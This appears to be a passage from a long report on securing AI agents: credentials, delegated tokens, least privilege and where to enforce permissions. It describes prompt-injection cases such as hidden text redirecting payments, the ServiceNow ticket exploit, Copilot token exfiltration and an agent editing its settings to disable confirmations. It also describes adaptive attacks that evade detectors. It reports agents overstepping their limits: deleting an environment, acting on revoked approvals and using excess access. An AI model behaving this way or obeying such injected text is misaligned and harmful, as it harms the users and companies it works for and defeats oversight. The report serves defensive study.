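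To be useful, a confirmation request has to reach the real person through a channel separate from the agent. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the authorisation server, which issues access tokens, contact the user directly, for example by a phone notification. Under their draft, clicking "approve" in the agent's chat window is not enough to authorise anything.

### A separate key for each agent

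An agent can use cryptography to prove its identity without sending a secret that others could copy. The runtime, or a secure chip next to it, creates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private key and gives out the public key. Other systems can use the public key to check a signature that only the private key could have made.

Kasselman and colleagues build on this. They treat an agent as a workload, the industry's word for a running program, and note that companies already know how to identify workloads. Each agent gets exactly one identifier. The best-established format is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), in which the procurement agent might be named "spiffe://manufacturer.example/agents/procurement". Anyone can type that name, so the agent also needs a credential that links the name to its key.

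A provisioning service issues the credential after checking the agent's surroundings, such as which machine it runs on, which software started it and how the company configured it. The credential expires soon afterwards, and the service repeats the checks before renewing it, which is a large improvement on the manufacturer's single review at launch. Some risk of theft remains with SPIFFE, because one of its credential formats is a short-lived token that works for whoever holds it.

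The agent can then use its credential to open a connection by mutual TLS. When a browser visits a secure website, normally only the website proves its identity. With mutual TLS, both sides present certificates and prove that they hold the matching private keys. The payment system can therefore refuse connections from any program except the procurement agent. The bookkeeping agent can likewise refuse a connection from an unknown program trying to send a forged payment record.

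However, mutual TLS protects only one connection at a time. Many companies place a proxy or load balancer in front of their systems, which ends the agent's connection and opens a new one. The payment system then receives the proxy's certificate instead of the agent's. Kasselman and colleagues suggest signing each request as well. The signature covers the content, so the check fails if someone changes $40,000 to $90,000 in transit. An attacker could still resend an unaltered copy, so a signed request should also include its intended recipient, an expiry time and a number that the recipient accepts only once.

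The same draft bars the language model from holding any of these credentials. The runtime stores them, so that hidden text in a supplier's email cannot make the model reveal them.

### The procurement agent's token, field by field

The agent's certificate identifies the software but not the person it is working for. Companies usually handle that with OAuth, the standard behind the screens where you allow an application to read your calendar. The user logs in at an authorisation server and approves certain kinds of access. The server then gives the application an access token, so the application never receives the user's password.

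Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. Fett, Campbell and colleagues address this in *RFC 9449* with DPoP ("demonstrating proof of possession"). When the agent asks for a token, it proves that it holds a private key, and the server puts a fingerprint of the matching public key into the token. The agent then signs a short proof for every request. Spring's *OAuth 2.0 DPoP-bound Access Tokens* explains that a thief who steals only the token cannot use it, because they cannot produce the proof. The protection fails if the attacker controls the runtime and can make it sign, but keeping the key in secure hardware still prevents the attacker from copying it for use elsewhere.

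Suppose a finance manager asks the procurement agent to pay this month's steel invoice. Before paying, the agent asks a sub-agent to check whether the company has already paid it. The table shows what their tokens for the payment system might contain, with the standard field names.

| Field | What it records | Procurement agent | Sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| iss | Server that issued the token | Company's authorisation server | Company's authorisation server |
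| sub | Person the work is for | Finance manager | Finance manager |
| client_id | Software that requested the token | Procurement agent | Sub-agent |
| act | Who is acting for that person | Absent | Sub-agent, with the procurement agent nested inside as the previous actor |
| aud | System that should accept the token | Payment system | Payment system |
| scope | Permitted actions | Read and approve payments | Read payments |
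| exp | Expiry | 10 minutes after issue | 2 minutes after issue |
| cnf | Fingerprint of the holder's public key | Procurement agent's key | Sub-agent's key |

When the procurement agent requests a payment, the payment system first checks that the token is genuine, current and meant for it, and that the agent holds the right key. It then considers both the user, identified in the token's "sub" field, and the agent, identified in "client_id", as Kasselman and colleagues require. If a buyer had made the request through the same agent, "sub" would contain the buyer's name and the payment system could refuse. With the manufacturer's current service account, the payment system cannot distinguish between users in this way.

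The procurement agent should call the sub-agent with a token that is valid only for that call, rather than passing on its own payment token. The sub-agent sends this token and its own credential to the authorisation server to get a new token, a procedure called token exchange. The server checks whether the procurement agent may delegate this work to the sub-agent. The new token still identifies the finance manager as the person the work is for, but it no longer includes permission to approve payments. If a hidden instruction reached the sub-agent, the sub-agent could not use this token to pay anyone.

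Whether permissions narrow at each step depends on how the company configures its server, because token exchange does not require each token to allow less than the one before it. *AI Identity* (2026) lists a protocol that would require this among the research still needed. *AIP* (2026) proposes letting an agent narrow a token itself and add a block to it at each delegation, without going back to a central server. Checking a simple token took 0.049 milliseconds in the faster of two test versions, and the system rejected all 600 attacks in its designers' tests. But the format is new, and every system that receives such a token would have to support it.

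### Acting as the user or for the user

Token exchange can also produce a token with no trace of the agent. *RFC 8693*, the token exchange standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls this impersonation, even if the user agreed to it. The agent receives the user's rights, and the receiving system cannot tell it apart from the user. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token shows that it is acting for someone else.

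The difference between impersonation and delegation matters most after something goes wrong. With impersonation, the manufacturer's log would show that the finance manager approved $40,000 at 2:14 a.m., whereas with delegation it would show that the procurement agent did so on the manager's behalf. Delegation would therefore let the company suspend the agent without locking the manager out, and work out which other payments the agent had made. The company could also set rules that apply only to agents, such as a lower payment limit than the manager's own.

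Impersonation is easier to introduce, because many older systems recognise only human users and have nowhere to record a second name. It also discloses less, since a token that lists every agent in a chain may reveal to an outside company how the manufacturer organises its work. For an agent that can spend money, these advantages seem too small to justify losing track of who acted.

Even delegation tokens give an incomplete record of a long chain. The receiving system should base its decision on the user and the current actor, and treat the nested list of earlier actors only as information. The list can help an investigator, but a payment system should not treat it as proof that each agent in the chain had permission to pass the task on. An IETF draft on delegation chains notes that token exchange does not define how to preserve and check the whole path from one exchange to the next. The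 draft proposes six versions of a chain token, which differ in how much of the path they disclose and how firmly it can be verified.

### Signed cards and attested code

Signatures can also protect agent cards. If the steel supplier signs its card, the procurement agent can detect a forgery, provided it got the supplier's public key from a source it already trusts. If the agent accepts whatever key the card points to, the signature gives no protection, because a forger can point to their own key.

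A2A makes signing agent cards optional, and a signature establishes only who published the card. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) stresses that the text in an authentic card may still be untrue or unsafe. A genuine company can exaggerate what its agent does, or an attacker can take over the company's publishing system and sign a card that contains hidden instructions. Lotfi and colleagues propose that an independent organisation check and sign individual skills, and that agents require this signature before handing over sensitive tasks. They accept that even this would not guarantee how the agent behaves at any given time.

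Code attestation addresses the risk that an agent's name and key are genuine but somebody has changed its software. Secure hardware calculates and signs a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The provisioning service compares this hash with that of the approved version before it issues a credential. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) applies the same idea to the model, because an agent could register with an approved model and later run an altered one.

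Attestation is practical when a company runs the model on its own machines. Many companies instead rent a model over the internet and have to trust the provider about which version is answering. The hash also covers only what the hardware measures. If that is the program and the model, a false bank account in the supplier notes will not change the hash. A matching hash doesn't show that only one copy of the agent exists, either. *AI Identity* describes a single identity running as hundreds of simultaneous copies that share a credential, which could distort any system that counts votes or ratings from agents. Kasselman and colleagues leave the choice of checks to each organisation and suggest several independent ones where the risk is high.

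### The state of the protocols

The Model Context Protocol's current rules, dated July 28, 2026, make authorisation optional, so a developer can publish a tool that requires no token (*Authorization*, 2026). Tools that do use authorisation over the web should follow a version of OAuth. The agent's software must state which server it wants a token for. That server must reject tokens meant for any other server, and must not pass the agent's token on to another service. A malicious inbox tool therefore couldn't use the token it received to access the payment system, as long as the payment system follows the rules.

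MCP's main omission concerns stolen tokens. It uses bearer tokens, and the standards it lists include neither DPoP nor mutual TLS, so a thief who copies a token from a log can use it at the server it was issued for until it expires. The specification recommends short-lived tokens to reduce the damage, but agents may work on one task for hours. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the July revision addresses long tasks partly by specifying how an agent can request a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens as the old ones expire. Access tokens can then stay short-lived, but the agent has to protect the longer-lived refresh token.

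Companies also want to control which tools their employees' agents connect to. Under the basic rules, each employee connects the agent to each service separately. A finalised extension to the Model Context Protocol moves this decision to the company's identity provider, the system that staff already log in to. The employee logs in once, and the company can see and restrict the connections. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, included the extension in a test of whether different vendors' products work together. Its invitation to the test, at Gartner's 2026 identity conference, listed three open questions: which agent is calling, what it may do, and whether that still applies in another organisation.

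At the IETF, the working group on workload identity, WIMSE, has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, which is still some way from being an approved standard. Some of the parts it relies on are also unfinished. According to minutes of the IETF's July meeting, the credential format was still being revised to address many comments about details, with the aim of finishing before the next meeting in San Francisco. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), a separate draft from Huawei, also uses the group's work to give agents independent identities. NIST is consulting on the same subject, as a later section describes.

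People involved in this work disagree about how much is missing. One of Kasselman's co-authors argues in IDPro's *Assembly Required* that the industry has "an assembly gap", not a standards gap, because OAuth, SPIFFE and other standards already work at very large scale and new proposals keep reinventing them. This argument is persuasive for the simplest case, in which one agent calls one tool for one user inside one company. The manufacturer could already build the procurement agent's token with existing standards.

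This argument is less persuasive for chains of agents that cross company boundaries. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) observes that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user across different kinds of token. Two companies could each follow the standards and still be unable to read each other's delegation records. Lotfi and colleagues argue that A2A itself has to carry proof of who started a task, because the protection works only if every agent in the chain applies it.

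### Valid credentials, bad instructions

The manufacturer could put all of this in place and still lose money to the steel fraud. Suppose the finance manager logs in securely, the procurement agent passes attestation, and its token is correct in every field. If hidden text in an email has led the model to use the thief's bank account, the runtime still signs the request, and the payment system confirms that the finance manager may approve payments and that this agent may act for the manager.

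*AI Identity* describes the general form of this situation, in which an agent carries out an attacker's instructions even though its token has a valid signature, the model's hash matches and every cryptographic check passes. As at Tymshare, stronger authentication would not help, because the credentials only identify who sent the request. The fraud is in the choice of bank account, which the payment system has to check some other way.

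## How does an agent end up using more access than it should?

An agent with genuine credentials can still exceed its authority. Its owner may have granted it too much access at the start, or someone with little access may steer it. It may also act on an approval that no longer holds, use other agents' access, combine permissions that are harmless separately, or change its own settings. Attackers exploit all of these weaknesses, some of which also cause damage without an attack.

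### Too much access from the start

The manufacturer gave the procurement agent's service account every permission it might need, as many developers do. *PRISM* (2026), which proposes a way to limit agents' tools, describes the usual practice as authorising an agent once per session and exposing every connected tool to it. The system then doesn't have to evaluate each request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give two examples: a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

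Suppose a finance manager asks the procurement agent to tidy up the steel supplier's duplicate contracts, and the agent overwrites the current contract with an old one. The manager had the right to ask, the agent's identity was correct, and there was no hidden text for a filter to find. The mistake was giving the agent all the access its job requires when this task needed much less. Least privilege would have prevented the loss, for example by letting the agent only propose contract changes.

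Something similar may have happened at Amazon in December 2025, when a tool that customers use to track their cloud spending failed in one of the company's 39 regions. According to TechTarget, the Financial Times quoted an anonymous source who said Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon disputed the report and blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role. It said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

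The two accounts disagree about how much the AI was to blame, but neither involves an attacker, and Amazon itself says the role was too broad. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, in which an agent uses access it already has to go beyond its task. In a containment failure, by contrast, the agent defeats a security control to get more access. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of an AISI cybersecurity test, without escaping their sandbox.

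### A low-privileged user and a powerful agent

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the confused deputy problem as an agent acting on a user's request to access a resource that the agent is permitted to access but the user is not. For example, a buyer who isn't allowed to approve payments might get the procurement agent to approve one. The payment system won't detect this unless it checks the buyer's permissions as well as the agent's.

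Attackers used this route against Instagram in 2026. Meta had an AI-assisted support tool that helped people who were locked out of their accounts. A stranger could ask it to reset someone else's password and have the reset link sent to the stranger's own email address. The stranger could then log in, unless the account's owner had turned on two-factor authentication. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected and date the breach to April 17, more than six weeks before Meta discovered it on May 31.

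Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, states that the AI tool "functioned as intended" and attributes the incident to a bug in a separate code path, which failed to check that the email address belonged to the account. If so, even a perfect model would not have prevented the attack, because the missing check was a comparison of two email addresses in ordinary software. The bug was also an identity failure, since the system never established that the requester owned the account.

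Checking the user's permissions doesn't help when an attacker can manipulate an agent run by a user with more access. In 2025 Costello, who also found the ServiceNow impersonation flaw, tested this with an account that could create support tickets but not read other people's. As AppOmni describes it, he created a ticket and used its description to instruct any agent reading it to copy in the contents of another, confidential ticket. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise Costello's ticket. The agent ran with the administrator's permissions, so it was able to copy the confidential contents into Costello's ticket, where he could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role.

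ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. That answer is narrowly defensible because customers can configure the product more safely, for instance by making an agent wait for a person's approval before it changes records. But the token design from the previous section would not have stopped this attack, because its "sub" field would correctly name the administrator. The system would also have to check who wrote the text that led to the action. A later section covers ways to track this.

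### Approvals that no longer apply

An agent can act on an approval that has since been withdrawn. For example, at 9:00 a finance manager approves payment of a steel invoice. A procurement agent reads the approval and starts comparing the invoice with the contract. At 9:10 the manager finds that half the steel is missing and withdraws the approval, but the agent still pays at 9:15. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Conventional software usually prevents it by combining the check and the action into one step that nothing can interrupt. *Mind the Gap* (2025) points out that agents have no such mechanism by default, and that circumstances can change while they reason between tool calls.

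Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected seventeen security advisories about flaws, all since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, an approval survived a change that should have cancelled it. In OpenClaw, for example, the agent would run a script the user had approved even after someone had rewritten it. In the other twelve, the approval didn't cover what the agent did in the first place. One product showed the user a command with some of its arguments missing, then ran the full version.

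Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models stop when they lose permission. Each agent did office-style tasks under a standing instruction to make a change only if its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the test withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions. The table shows how often the agent finished the job without authority. Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because its provider refused some runs.

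| Model | No signal | Told about the change | Could look up the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

The stronger models nearly always stopped when someone told them about the change. Apart from GPT-5.6 Sol, they were much worse at discovering it on their own. The first column is a little unfair to the models because in many runs no tool could have revealed the change. But in 14 of the 36 runs, their ordinary reading tools would have shown it, and GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 of those 14 runs and Gemma in 13.

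Ordinary performance tests can miss an agent's use of access it no longer has. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable permission to three customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark and withdrew it just before the agent was due to change the database. Four of the five models still made the change every time, and the benchmark gave them full marks because it checks only the final state of the database.

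The design error is to assume that an approval stays valid until the agent uses it. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the system carrying out the action check the approval again in the same step. All the evidence must belong to one approval, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose a manager approves a payment under version 7 of the steel contract. The contract moves to version 8, and a second manager approves a payment under the new version, then withdraws that approval. A careless check would find a live approval (the first manager's) and paperwork naming the current contract version (the second manager's). It would then let the payment through, although no live approval covers it.

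This check took less than a millisecond longer on average than a simpler check of the approval. It protects only actions that pass through it, and only against changes to facts that someone has listed.

An agent can also keep permissions for months after it stops needing them. The manufacturer might let the agent change contracts during the year-end rush and forget to revoke the permission afterward. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory and permissions between sessions, found mechanisms for granting and checking permissions but almost none for revoking them while an agent runs or letting them expire.

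### Access through other agents

If the procurement agent lends its service account to the sub-agent that looks for duplicate payments, hidden text in an old invoice could make the sub-agent issue a new payment. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes how a compromised sub-agent can do damage beyond its task because nobody narrowed the authority passed to it. The paper calls for cryptographic proof that a person originally granted the authority used at every step. Bhushan adds that a sub-agent should never receive more authority than its parent had.

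Narrowing the agent's own access would not have stopped the hidden instruction in Costello's ticket, because the extra access came from a more powerful agent. The agent that read the ticket was meant for categorising. When it couldn't carry out the instruction, ServiceNow's software found another agent that could change records and gave it the job. Administrators may not have known this was possible. By default, agents published to the same chat channel joined one team and could find each other. AppOmni recommends separate teams, each with only the agents needed for one kind of task.

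The manufacturer's bookkeeping agent has a similar weakness because it accepts the procurement agent's payment records without checking them. Anyone who can steer the procurement agent can therefore alter the accounts without having access to them. To prevent this, the bookkeeping agent's runtime would have to check that whoever started each request had the authority to make it, even when the request comes from a trusted agent.

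### Harmless permissions that combine badly

The procurement agent's job includes reading contracts and sending email, and together these let it send the steel supplier's prices to a competitor. Likewise, an agent that can both record a new bank account and approve payments can pay a thief by itself. Companies have long divided such duties between employees, so that one person enters a supplier's bank details and another pays the invoice.

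A security researcher at GitHub demonstrated a combination like this in 2025 in Copilot Chat, a coding agent for the VS Code editor. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that the agent could read local files without asking the user, because approving every read would have been tedious. It could also open pages in a simple browser that GitHub had intended for testing websites on the user's own machine but that also loaded outside sites. The researcher hid instructions in a bug report. When a user asked about the report, the agent read the file that held the user's GitHub access token, then opened a web address containing the token, which sent it to the site's owner. The browser now asks for confirmation before opening an unfamiliar address.

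Someone had presumably judged each tool safe enough to run unattended, and on its own, each nearly was. The mistake is reviewing permissions one at a time. A company can't review every combination, because 20 permissions can form more than a million sets. It can instead look for the few pairings that matter most, such as access to private data together with any way of sending data out, and split those permissions between agents or require a person's approval.

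Agents that work together may recombine permissions that the company split between them. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how permissions spread over several agents can add up across departments and security zones, and proposes analysing them before deployment to find configurations that need redesign or an approval step. If the contract agent can message the email agent, the supplier's prices can still leave the company, even though each agent would pass a review of its own permissions.

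### Agents that can change their own limits

VS Code had another flaw in 2025, which several researchers found independently. The agent could edit files in the user's project without approval, and one of those files held the editor's settings. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes an attack in which instructions hidden in a source file or web page led the agent to add a line to the settings that turned off all requests for confirmation. The change took effect immediately, and the agent could then run any command on the user's computer.

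GitHub explains that the editor saved each edit before asking users to keep or undo it, so the "keep" button did nothing. Embrace The Red reported the flaw on June 29, 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in August. The agent can no longer edit files outside the project, and GitHub announced that edits to sensitive files, such as configuration files, would need the user's confirmation.

The procurement agent would have the same flaw if its payment limit were stored in a file it could edit or in its memory. A supplier's email could then get the agent to raise the limit before paying. Anderson's rule that nobody can tamper with the reference monitor must also apply to the agent it restrains. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges, and to forbid unapproved delegation unless it has an expiry time and a record of who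 granted what. A ban on self-editing may be too narrow because, as Embrace The Red notes, developers often run several agents in one project, and one could rewrite another's settings.

### Why least privilege is harder for agents

Most of these failures would do less damage if each agent had only the access it needed, but this is hard to arrange. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) compare agents with phone apps. An app usually has a fixed purpose. Its developer can list the permissions it needs, the user can see them at installation, and an analyst can read the code to check that each one is necessary. An agent has no such code to read, because the model chooses the steps after it receives the task.

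For example, a user might ask an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs permission to open that issue and write in its comment box, but no other access to the user's account. Nobody could have written a policy this specific before the request arrived. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions have to change, but by now the model's input contains text from the web page, and an attacker may have written that text. A model that works out the new permissions from this input might grant the access the attacker wants. Clearing the input first would be safe, but the agent would lose track of what it had been doing.

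### Permissions worked out for each task

Some researchers argue that agents make least privilege easier to apply. Companies give employees permissions by role because nobody could reissue a person's access for every task, but an agent's task arrives as text that software can read. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) therefore proposes computing permissions from the agent's role, company policy and the task when someone assigns the work. The agent never receives credentials outside those permissions, so it cannot misuse those credentials, however capable it becomes.

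This argument is strong for a task like the GitLab comment, which plainly needs no payment credential. It is weaker for work that requires dangerous access, because the agent can still misuse whatever access it receives. It is also weaker when a request, such as "sort out the overdue suppliers", could require almost any access.

Choosing the right tools is not enough, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends also limiting whether the current step may use a tool, which recipient and amount the call may contain, how much data comes back, and what a sub-agent receives. PAuth, a system it discusses, derives such limits from the wording of the request, but the paper warns that requests can be ambiguous and that a manipulated one may ask for too much. Capping these limits at the user's own permissions would contain an inflated request from a buyer, but it would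 do little if a finance manager with broader permissions pasted in a supplier's text without reading it closely.

If the system keeps refusing legitimate steps, employees will press for broader permissions, and the agent will again have more access than it should. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends that researchers report wrongful refusals and the burden on users alongside the attacks prevented.

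Leaving the choice to the model is not a good substitute. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which 6 of the agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed more than 30% of the time. *PRISM* instead tests which tools a task needs. It withholds tools, checks whether the agent can still finish, and uses the results to estimate the outcome for untried combinations. This should suit recurring work, such as monthly invoices, better than new kinds of requests.

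Even a permission carefully derived from the user's request can lack the most important detail. From "pay this month's steel invoice if it matches the contract", software can work out that the agent needs to make one payment to the steel supplier, and it can take the maximum amount from the contract. But the request doesn't include the supplier's bank account. If the system takes the account from the supplier's email or the agent's memory, an attacker can choose where the money goes, as in the steel fraud.

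## Where should an agent's permissions be enforced?

A company can check an agent's actions in seven places: the model, a classifier that screens text or actions, the runtime, a gateway between the agent and its tools, the service that owns the data, the operating system, and a person who approves or refuses. The service that owns the data is usually the best place for a firm limit, because every request has to reach it and nothing the model reads can change its rules. Checks in the other places can catch what this service misses.

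A fraudulent payment illustrates the differences. A thief posing as the steel supplier emails the procurement agent this month's invoice for $40,000, with hidden text stating that the supplier has changed banks. A finance manager asks the agent to pay the invoice if it matches the contract. It matches, so the model outputs a tool call to approve $40,000 for the steel supplier, payable to the thief's account. The manager has the right to ask, the agent's token is valid and the amount is correct; only the account number is wrong.

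The table compares the seven places, using Anderson's three conditions for a reference monitor.

| Place | Information available | Safe from tampering? | Always invoked? | Small enough to verify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The whole input and its meaning | No, input text can change its behaviour | Only for actions it proposes itself | No |
| Classifier | The text or action it receives | No, attackers can word text to pass | If the runtime sends everything through it | No |
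| Runtime | Tool calls, the user's request, earlier results | Only if the agent cannot edit it | Misses actions inside scripts | The rules are, the whole runtime may not be |
| Gateway | Tool calls that pass through it | Yes, if it runs separately | Misses built-in tools | Usually |
| Service that owns the data | The request, the token, its own records | Yes, if the agent cannot change its rules | Yes, for its own data | The check can be |
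| Operating system or sandbox | Files, programs, network connections | Mostly, but sandboxes have flaws | Yes, on that machine | Rarely |
| Person | Whatever the screen shows | No, people can be misled | Only when asked | No |

### The model's training and instructions

The model has the request, the contract and the email in its context, so it could identify a change of bank in hidden text as suspicious. The company can instruct it never to pay an unconfirmed account, and the developer can train it to ignore commands in retrieved text. If this works, the model explains the problem to the manager instead of outputting the payment call.

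How often hijacking an agent works depends on the attacker. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests that used AgentDojo, an open-source benchmark from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a Slack chat system, a travel service and a bank. Each test pairs a user's legitimate task with an attacker's task hidden in data the agent reads. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models most resistant to hijacking at the time.

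The strongest attack in the existing benchmark succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks against this model using some of the workspace tasks, then tested them on workspace tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the company. When CAISI tried each of five attack tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

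Published defences have held up no better against attackers who adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks that broke twelve of them, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most. In one of the attack methods, a language model suggests rewordings of an attack, a program tries them on the defended system, and the most promising ones go into the next round.

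Two of the defences only change the prompt, by marking out the trusted text or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. The benchmark's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, switching from the standard attacks to the adaptive one raised the success rate from 2% to 96%. One successful attack presented the malicious steps as a validation the system required before it could carry out the user's request. The thief could describe the new bank account in the same way.

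Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets and tested models that are now old. Newer models resist much better. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and government institutes, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that every model was hijacked, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The competitors could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which a real attacker usually wouldn't. But they kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate, so they were not running out of attacks that worked. If each email had a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would need to send about 200 on average.

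Gray Swan turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark, and Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 1.0% with 15 attempts. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2% with 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. These scores depend on which attacks are in the test. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, when the results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

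TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat, but more often on attacks that arrived through tools and external content. The steel email belongs to the second group because it arrives through a tool.

### Classifiers

A classifier is a separate, usually small, model that labels text or actions as safe or unsafe. If it screens incoming text, it might stop the steel email before the main model reads it. A classifier that screens actions might approve the payment call, because it looks like an ordinary payment to a known supplier.

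Nasr and colleagues got past three commercial or open detectors more than 90% of the time and a fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts did not look like attacks. One was a note stating that a new company policy required every rescheduled meeting to be logged by deleting a certain file. A detector strict enough to block that note would also block a lot of legitimate office email, including notices that a supplier has changed banks. The attackers saw the detector's confidence score after each try. A thief emailing the manufacturer would not see that score, but could buy or download the same detector and practise on it.

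Classifiers still reduce the number of successful attacks. Anthropic uses classifiers it calls probes to inspect tool results before the model acts on them. Gray Swan tested the probes with an automated attacker that made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. It had trained the attacker on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. The table shows the results for models with extended reasoning switched on.

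| Model | Successful attempts without probes | Scenarios breached without probes | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios breached with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

The probes stopped more than three-quarters of the successful attempts on Fable 5.1, but a persistent attacker still got through in 18 scenarios. The most capable of the three models was the easiest to hijack, so a company cannot assume that upgrading its model will make its agent safer. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, now adds a second classifier by default, which blocks dangerous outgoing tool calls. An attacker then has to get past both, which helps, but both are learned models, and neither meets Anderson's conditions any better than the model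 it protects.

### Written rules for each tool call

A tool call has a name and a fixed set of arguments, such as a recipient and an amount, so ordinary software can check it against written rules. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) introduces a language for such rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under certain conditions, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. For the procurement agent, a rule might allow one payment of up to $40,000 to the steel supplier.

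In Progent, a language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. The rules may need to change as the agent reads more. For example, if a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in Alice's email, the first rules allow only a search for that email. If the list includes posting a summary of recent messages to the user's Slack account, the language model proposes rules that allow this too. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the old and new rules. If the new rules only remove permissions, they take effect at once. If they would allow any call that the old ones didn't, someone has to approve them. Even if hidden instructions in one of the messages lead the language model to propose a rule that lets the agent forward the inbox to a stranger, the solver detects the extra permission.

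With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. This test automatically approved every request for wider permissions, to imitate a careless user. When a careful reviewer checked the requests instead, no attack succeeded. Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks aimed at Progent itself, including text telling the language model to allow all tools, which raised the success rate only slightly. But *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that permission updates still depend on a language model to filter malicious instructions out of tool results. This reliance matters most when nobody reviews the wider permissions.

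Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply a harder test to *Sapien*, a newer system from Google. They assume that the attacker already controls the model completely, and ask whether the rules allow any sequence of tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Sapien's rules can refer to what the agent has already done. For example, if the user asks the agent to refund whoever sent them money last week, the agent must first list last week's transactions, and can then send money only to a sender and in an amount on that list.

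On AgentDojo, the rules excluded 93% to 95% of 949 attacks, depending on which of four models wrote the rules. With the rules, the agents completed 1 to 5 fewer of the 97 tasks. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks with realistic software, the attacks misuse tools that the task requires, as in the steel fraud. There the rules excluded 64.6% of 212 attacks, compared with 32.4% for a simple list of permitted tools.

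Such rules would stop the steel payment if they required the account to come from the company's list of confirmed accounts. If they fixed the supplier and the amount but left the account open, the payment would go through. Tiffany and colleagues found this mistake in their own results, where a rule specified which scheduled payment the agent could edit but not who could receive the money.

Other systems reduce task completion more. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a drop of 8.6 percentage points in its interactive mode. When the test inserted the attacker's tool call directly, as if the model were fully compromised, 18 of 609 attacks still succeeded. The choice of rules can matter more than the software that enforces them. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested two policies on the same engine. The agent completed 62.5% of its tasks under one policy and 33.2% under the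 stricter one, which refused consequential actions once the agent had read anything untrusted. The next section covers such rules, which track where data came from.

### Runtime or gateway

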